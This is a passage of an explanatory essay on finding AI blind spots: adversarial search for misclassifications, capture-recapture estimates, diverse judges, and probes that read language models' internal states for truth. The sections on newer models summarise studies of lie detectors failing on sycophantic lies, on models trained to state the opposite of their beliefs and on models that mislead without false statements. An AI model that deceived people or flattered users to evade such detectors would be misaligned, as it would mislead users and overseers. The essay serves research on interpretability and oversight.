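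An overall score can hide a serious failure. Suppose 4% of the questions in a medical test are about one group of patients, and a model gets half of those questions wrong. It will still score about 95% overall if it answers 97% of the other questions correctly. Several methods search directly for groups on which a model does poorly.

In *Beat the Machine* (2015), Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost designed a game that paid people to find examples a program would misclassify, such as offensive web pages it would label harmless. Players earned more when the program was more confident in its mistake. They found more errors than standard checks did, and many more of the errors that the program made with high confidence. The errors often belonged to whole categories that the program had missed.

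*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that guides the search for a classifier's confident mistakes. For example, an image classifier trained only on black dogs and white or brown cats may learn to use colour alone, and then confidently call a white dog a cat. The program sorts the classifier's confident answers into groups with similar features and gives a person a few from each group to check. It then selects more answers from the groups where mistakes have been found, while still occasionally trying the others, so finding a few white dogs would quickly lead it to more.

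Researchers rarely know how many blind spots a model has, so it is hard to tell how many these methods miss. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, solved this by using artificial images to train models with known blind spots. They found that how well several search methods worked depended on how many blind spots a model had and which features defined them. A method that finds one kind of blind spot may therefore miss another.

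Song and colleagues adapted the idea for language models in *Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base* (2025). They questioned models about passages from a large reference collection. When a model made a mistake, their program searched for similar passages to test it on next. This takes far fewer questions than testing the model on every passage, but answers are checked against the collection, so the search cannot find errors that the model shares with it.

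The same limit applies to human searchers. They can discover that a subject is missing from a model's training only if they know about it themselves. If the model's output repeats a false belief they hold, they won't notice the error. If the output is true but they reject it, they will report it as a fault. For example, scholars in 1633 who thought the Earth stood still would have expected a large reward in *Beat the Machine* for reporting a model's output that it moves.

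### Estimating how many faults remain

When two teams search the same model separately, the overlap between their findings can help estimate how many faults both missed. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and release them, then count the marked fish in a second catch.

Suppose one team finds 40 faults and another finds 30, with 12 in common. The second team found 12 of the first team's 40 faults, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all faults, the total is 100. In general, to estimate the total, multiply the number of faults each team found and divide by the overlap, which here gives 40 × 30 / 12. Together the teams found 58 different faults, so about 42 remain undiscovered.

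This assumes that a fault found by one team is no more likely than any other to be found by the second. Two teams with similar training will probably try similar questions and so find more of the same faults. If that raises the overlap to 24, the estimate falls to 40 × 30 / 24, or 50, although the model still has 100 faults.

| | Independent teams | Teams with shared habits |
|---|---|---|
| Faults in common | 12 | 24 |
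| Different faults found | 58 | 46 |
| Estimated total | 100 | 50 |
| Estimated faults remaining | 42 | 4 |
| Actual faults remaining | 42 | 54 |

Shared habits therefore make the search less successful while making it look almost complete. The estimate can also be too high. If the teams divide the subjects between them and find only 6 of the same faults, it rises to 200.

Using AI models as the two teams would not guarantee independence. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) had 12 models write programs for the same 224 problems and found that the programs often failed on the same inputs. Voting among them brought less than half the improvement it would have if they had failed independently. Models that share weaknesses in writing programs may also share weaknesses in searching for faults, though the models in this study only wrote programs.

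Capture-recapture also covers only faults that the teams had some chance of finding. If both teams believe that the Earth is flat, neither will record the model's belief in a flat Earth as a fault, and the estimated total will not include it.

### Judges from different social positions

One way to make the searchers less alike is to choose people with different life experiences, as Harding recommends in her account of strong objectivity. *NLPositionality* (2023), by Sebastin Santy and colleagues, shows how to compare such people's judgements with a model's. The researchers collected 16,299 judgements from 1,096 volunteers in 87 countries about whether certain actions were socially acceptable and whether certain statements were hateful. They then compared each group's judgements with those of widely used models and with the labels in existing datasets.

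The models and labels were generally closest to the judgements of younger, white, Western and university-educated people. They were furthest from those of non-binary people and people whose first language was not English. *NLPositionality* attributes such differences partly to developers' choices, such as which raters to hire and which languages to include.

This shows researchers where to look for errors, but it does not show that the models were wrong. On moral questions there may be no answer everyone would accept as correct, and on factual ones the majority may be right. If people who have worked as carers say that a model greatly underestimates how long the work takes, for example, researchers can check its estimate against time diaries.

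Averaging the judgements can hide this information. Suppose 5 of 100 judges have worked as carers. Four of them object to an answer, and nobody else does. The overall rate of objection is 4%, which a developer might ignore, but the rate is 80% among the carers, who are best placed to know. In part of their study, Jiang and colleagues collected 25 people's ratings of each answer. They found that reward models and AI judges matched human ratings less well when people disagreed about an answer, even among answers of similar overall quality. An AI judge is therefore a poor substitute for a varied group of people when those people would disagree.

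Other methods record more about where a judgement comes from. Murray-Rust and colleagues describe "annotator fingerprinting", which examines how a model's behaviour relates to the positions of the people who labelled its data. They also describe reflexive annotation, developed by Arzberger and colleagues, in which people label an example and explain how their position affected their choice. These explanations could help a developer tell whether an objection comes from a fact someone learned at work or from a difference in values. The method depends on people understanding what influenced them, which Harding thinks they often cannot do alone.

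Judges from varied backgrounds can expose falsehoods and omissions that some groups know about. They can also defend a true answer that most raters would reject, if developers pay attention to the minority. But they cannot correct a mistake that every living person makes. In the flat-earth world, developers could recruit judges from every country and occupation without finding anyone who knew the Earth was round, although a sailor might mention that distant ships seem to sink below the horizon.

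They may also notice an experience that has no name yet, which the other methods would probably miss. Before 1975, women who had left jobs because of harassment could have told a developer that a model's list of reasons for leaving work was incomplete, but only if they could answer in their own words. A form that only asked them to rate the list from one to five would have lost the information, just as "personal reasons" did on Carmita Wood's claim.

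## Finding blind spots by reading a model's internal states

A model may have learned things that don't appear in its answers. A model from Silver's flat-earth world, for example, might predict shadows with the geometry of a sphere while writing that the Earth is flat. Researchers who never thought to compare its predictions with its statements might find a sign of the conflict in the numbers the model calculates as it reads a sentence about the Earth's shape.

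A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, it calculates a list of numbers for every token, often thousands long, using the lists from the layer before. These lists are its internal states. Anyone with access to the weights can read the numbers, but they come with no explanation of what they mean.

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, take three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for when a pattern in a model's internal states represents truth. The pattern must carry information about whether a statement is true, the model must use it to perform its task, and it must be possible for the pattern to be wrong. To explain the second condition, they imagine an investor whose uncle is always mistaken about the stock market. By reversing the uncle's tips, the investor makes accurate forecasts. But the uncle doesn't believe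 these forecasts, since he buys shares according to his own. Researchers could likewise extract accurate answers that the model itself doesn't use.

### How a probe works

The usual tool for reading internal states is a probe, a small classifier. Researchers label a set of statements true or false, run them through the model, and record its internal state, a list of numbers, at the end of each statement. The probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the statement is true. Training adjusts the probe's weights to fit the labels and leaves the language model unchanged. The researchers then test the probe on statements about a new subject, to check that it has not just learned patterns specific to the first.

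Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes on LLaMA 30B, an early model from Meta. Probes trained on other subjects, such as animals and cities, classified scientific statements as true or false with 81% to 83% accuracy. When the researchers negated the statements, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, worse than guessing. Adding negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated scientific statements only to between 53% and 60%. The probes had apparently learned something that correlates with truth in sentences without "not". Similarly, an image classifier trained only on pictures of cows on grass and camels on sand may call a cow on a beach a camel.

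### Contrast-consistent search

These probes need someone who knows the right answers. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed a method that does not, called contrast-consistent search. It takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and runs it through the model twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". The researchers subtract the average state for all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" state, and do the same for "No", so that the probe can't simply tell the two words apart. The probe gives the "Yes" version a probability *p*₊ of being true and the "No" version a probability *p*₋. Training looks for the weights that make this penalty smallest:

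(*p*₊ − (1 − *p*₋))² + min(*p*₊, *p*₋)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second term rewards confidence, because otherwise a probe could avoid any penalty by assigning 50% to every statement. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a penalty of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25, and 1 and 0 give 0.

Across five models and ten sets of questions, the method was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for probes trained with labels. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by first showing them wrongly answered questions. Accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9% for one model's own answers, but rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%, for the probe on its internal states.

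The method did much worse when Levinstein and Herrmann tried it on simple statements and their negations, with accuracy between 50% and 57%. Most of the probes had reduced the penalty by detecting which sentence contained a negation.

### Truth directions

If an internal state is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, there may be a direction in that space that leads from false statements to true ones. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, looked for one in Meta's LLaMA-2 models by subtracting the average state for false statements from the average state for true ones. In the larger models, a direction found with statements on one subject often separated true from false statements on another. Probes trained on comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" were more than 95% accurate on statements about the meanings of Spanish words.

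Marks and Tegmark checked that the probes were not simply detecting likely text. After the words "The city of Paris is not in", the largest model gave "France" a higher probability than any other country, even though "France" makes the sentence false. For negated statements about Spanish words, truth and probability had a correlation of −0.89, so a probe that detected likely text would usually have been wrong.

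They also tested whether the model used the direction. They added it to the model's internal state while the model processed a false statement, then had the model label the statement as true or false. On their scale, 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model called false statements true as confidently as it did real truths. A direction learned from statements about cities scored 0.81 in the largest model. The reverse test, subtracting the direction from true statements to make the model call them false, scored 0.95. This is good evidence that Harding's second condition can be met, at least for simple facts.

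*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) offers one explanation of how such a direction forms. In text, true statements tend to appear near other true statements and false ones near other false ones, so a model that separates the two can predict the next words better. Ravfogel and colleagues reproduced the effect in a very small model and found a similar pattern in larger ones.

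The sceptic can also argue from this explanation. In the flat-earth world, the most reliable books on farming and medicine would also describe the Earth as flat. Because that claim would appear mainly among true ones, the model might learn to represent it as true.

### Tests on newer models

Later tests have confirmed some of this early work and found serious limits. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) partly explains the trouble with negation. Probes trained on simple facts classified similar facts almost perfectly from the fourth layer on, but they misclassified nearly every negated statement in layers four to ten. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both kinds of statement.

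*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes generally carried over between definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics, but failed on sycophantic lies, in which a model says what the user wants to hear. A single probe trained on all the kinds of truth and lying together performed well again, so the models' internal states did contain the information. However, this method needed labelled examples of the kind of lie it was meant to catch. Training after pretraining had also moved sycophantic lies further from other falsehoods in the models' internal states. This is discouraging because a model trained on human approval may misstate the truth to please people.

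A model can also play a character who believes falsehoods, such as a conspiracy theorist. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) collected 8,916 responses from three models playing such characters and tested whether eight existing probes followed the facts or the character's beliefs. Many failed, especially when the researchers compared right and wrong answers from the same character.

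Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested four lie detectors on 31 models, the largest with a trillion weights. When prompts led the models to lie, all four detectors worked better on more capable models. Cooney then tested the detectors on 13 models trained to say the opposite of what they believed, using the models' written reasoning to check their beliefs. The detectors that relied on internal states or word probabilities did much worse on these models. Another language model that read the reasoning still reached 82% accuracy, averaged over lies and honest answers, partly because Cooney had chosen beliefs that appeared in that reasoning. Cooney concludes that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

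It is hard to improve on simply asking a model whether it told the truth. When Anthropic had models classify their own statements as truthful or not, the models rated a lie as more likely to be untruthful than an honest statement in about 82% of pairs. Anthropic's best method raised this to 88%, but more complicated methods, including truth probes, brought little clear improvement.

Even a perfect detector of falsehood would miss some blind spots. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) found that some models can reliably mislead people without stating anything false. Carmita Wood's "personal reasons" was not exactly false either, so a truth probe would not have flagged it. A probe may also have to classify statements that the model represents as neither true nor false. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025)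 addresses this with a probe that has more than two categories, so it doesn't have to classify every statement as true or false.

### Truth or common belief?

A deeper objection would apply even to a probe that passed all these tests. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that contrast-consistent search does not single out truth. Take any property that divides questions into two groups. A probe that assigns 1 to "yes" and 0 to "no" for every question in one group, and the reverse in the other, is always consistent and confident, so its penalty is zero.

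"What most people believe" is such a property. If most people have an opinion on a question, and most of them believe a statement, then most of them reject its negation. The table shows what two perfect probes would answer, one for truth and one for common belief:

| Statement | Truth | Common belief |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1 | 1 |
| Rome is in Brazil | 0 | 0 |
| People use only a tenth of their brains | 0 | 1 |
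| Venus takes longer to rotate once than to orbit the Sun | 1 | 0 |

Both probes give each statement and its negation opposite answers, so both have a penalty of zero on every row. Adding more rules of probability would exclude some properties, but Levinstein and Herrmann argue that it would not come close to isolating truth.

The theorem shows that such probes exist but doesn't show that training will find them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested this on a model with 70 billion weights, where the probes had to sort film reviews into positive and negative. When they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and many of the probes sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word. When they added a sentence giving the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's.

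In a subtler version, the task was to identify the topic of a text. Alice had answered earlier examples correctly, except that she deliberately mislabeled texts about companies because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the probes then reproduced her wrong answers about companies but did well on other topics. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that, in the film experiment, the probes may have detected something simpler than Alice's opinion, such as whether two words in the prompt matched. But they expect the problem to persist, because a model that predicts internet text needs to represent the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people.

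Labels cannot show which probe tracks truth and which tracks common belief if they come only from statements people are right about. Both probes would score perfectly on a thousand statements like the first two in the table. Marks and Tegmark accept that their uncontroversial statements cannot distinguish truth from common belief. If the labels contain popular errors, a probe for common belief will score higher than a probe for truth, just as Christiano's human simulator gets more approval than the direct translator.

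Better data would include equal numbers of all four kinds of statement, each labelled true or false by measurement or proof. With 250 of each kind, the truth probe would still score 100%, but the probe for common belief would score 50%.

That would leave a probe for what experts believe, which agrees with truth on all four rows. To separate the two, researchers need statements that experts misjudged when the training text was written but whose truth is now known. The exponent of matrix multiplication provides such a statement for models trained before October 2026. A vintage model such as talkie could supply more, because most geologists in 1930 rejected the idea that continents move. If a probe on such a model classified continental drift as true, it would be tracking more than expert opinion. If it did not, either the probe was tracking expert opinion or the model had never worked out the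 answer. Nobody can write such labels for the errors that all experts share today.

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes judging a candidate belief representation by four standards together. It should be accurate and coherent, the model should use it, and it should work uniformly across subjects. Uniformity matters most for blind spots, because it would justify applying a probe tested on settled questions to unsettled ones. However, a representation of what experts accept might also be coherent and uniform, help the model predict text, and be accurate on every question that people can check.

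### Knowledge that a model does not express

Probes can show that a model's internal states contain correct information missing from its answers, although they cannot yet establish what the model believes. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) measured this with about 1,700 questions, such as who wrote a book or which company made a vehicle. For each question, the researchers collected 1,000 answers from each of three models with seven to nine billion weights, and added the correct answer if the model had not produced it.

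One study measured a model's knowledge of a fact as the share of right-wrong answer pairs in which the right answer scores higher. The scores can come from the probabilities the model gives to words or from a probe that reads its internal states. One question asked which company produced the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its name with a BMW engine. It had two right answers and four wrong ones, making eight pairs. Scoring answers by how likely the model was to write them got three pairs right. Asking the model whether each answer was true got five right, and the probe got all eight.

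On average, the probe found 40% more knowledge than the best outside method. If the outside method ranked 50% of the pairs correctly, for example, the probe would rank 70% correctly. The advantage was 57% for Google's Gemma but only 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer first even though the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts.

Using the probe to choose among the sampled answers raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the samples had always included the correct answer, so part of what the models had learned was almost impossible to get by asking.

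This is the best evidence here that a model can contain information it does not output. But the answers came from a public database, so people already knew them, and the experiment does not show that the models contained truths absent from their sources. Gekhman and colleagues also did not test larger models, which may output more of the information they contain.

### Chess concepts that people lacked

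Finding knowledge that people lack requires a different method, because nobody can label examples of it. The clearest example comes from AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that probes could recover many human chess concepts from the program, although it had not been trained on human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for concepts that human players lacked.

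They began with positions in which AlphaZero had clearly preferred one sequence of moves to another. For each, they searched for a simple direction in its internal states along which the preferred sequence always scored higher. This produced many candidates, most of them useless, so they applied two filters:

1. **Teachability.** They trained another network, which did not know the concept, on positions that illustrated it. They kept the concept only if this helped the network with new positions of the same kind. The filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.
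2. **Novelty.** They compared AlphaZero's games with games between human experts, and kept a concept only if it contained information found in AlphaZero's games but not in the human ones. This removed 27.1% of the rest.

Of every 1,000 candidates, about 17 would pass both filters. In an example from the published version of the work (Schut et al., 2025), White's pieces are well placed to attack the black king, and most players would continue the attack. AlphaZero instead withdraws its queen to start slowly regrouping on the other side of the board.

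Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried to solve positions based on the surviving concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new positions. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice:

| Player | Correct before (%) | Correct after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 42 |
| Second | 33 | 58 |
| Third | 25 | 42 |
| Fourth | 38 | 44 |

The average rose from 24% to 46.5%. Schut and colleagues call the study preliminary. It had only four players and no comparison group, so some of the gain could have come from practice or from easier positions in the second test. Still, it suggests that people can learn something from a machine's internal states that they had not learned from centuries of human play.

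### Where no game decides who is right

The researchers could treat AlphaZero's moves as correct because it plays better than any person. This assumption can fail. KataGo was also superhuman, but it misjudged stones arranged in a ring. In a game, though, an opponent can expose such a mistake by winning.

If researchers extracted an unfamiliar concept from a language model's internal states as it read about depression, neither of Schut's filters would show whether the concept was an insight or an error, because false ideas can be new and, like astrology, easy to teach. The researchers would have to use the concept to predict how patients respond to treatment and then wait for the results. The novelty filter would also be harder to apply, because a language model has no equivalent of AlphaZero's own games, a large body of experience that doesn't come from people.

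Reading internal states also cannot reveal a concept that the model never formed. Burns and colleagues note that their method works only if a model can evaluate whether a statement is true and does so while processing it. A model trained on medieval medicine might have internal states that distinguish towns where fevers spread from towns where they did not, without representing any living thing that spreads them. A biologist today could write statements about bacteria, label them as true or false, and train a probe on that model. Even if the probe worked, the concept of bacteria might have come from the biologist rather than the model. Medieval physicians could not have tried this, because they would not have known what statements to write.
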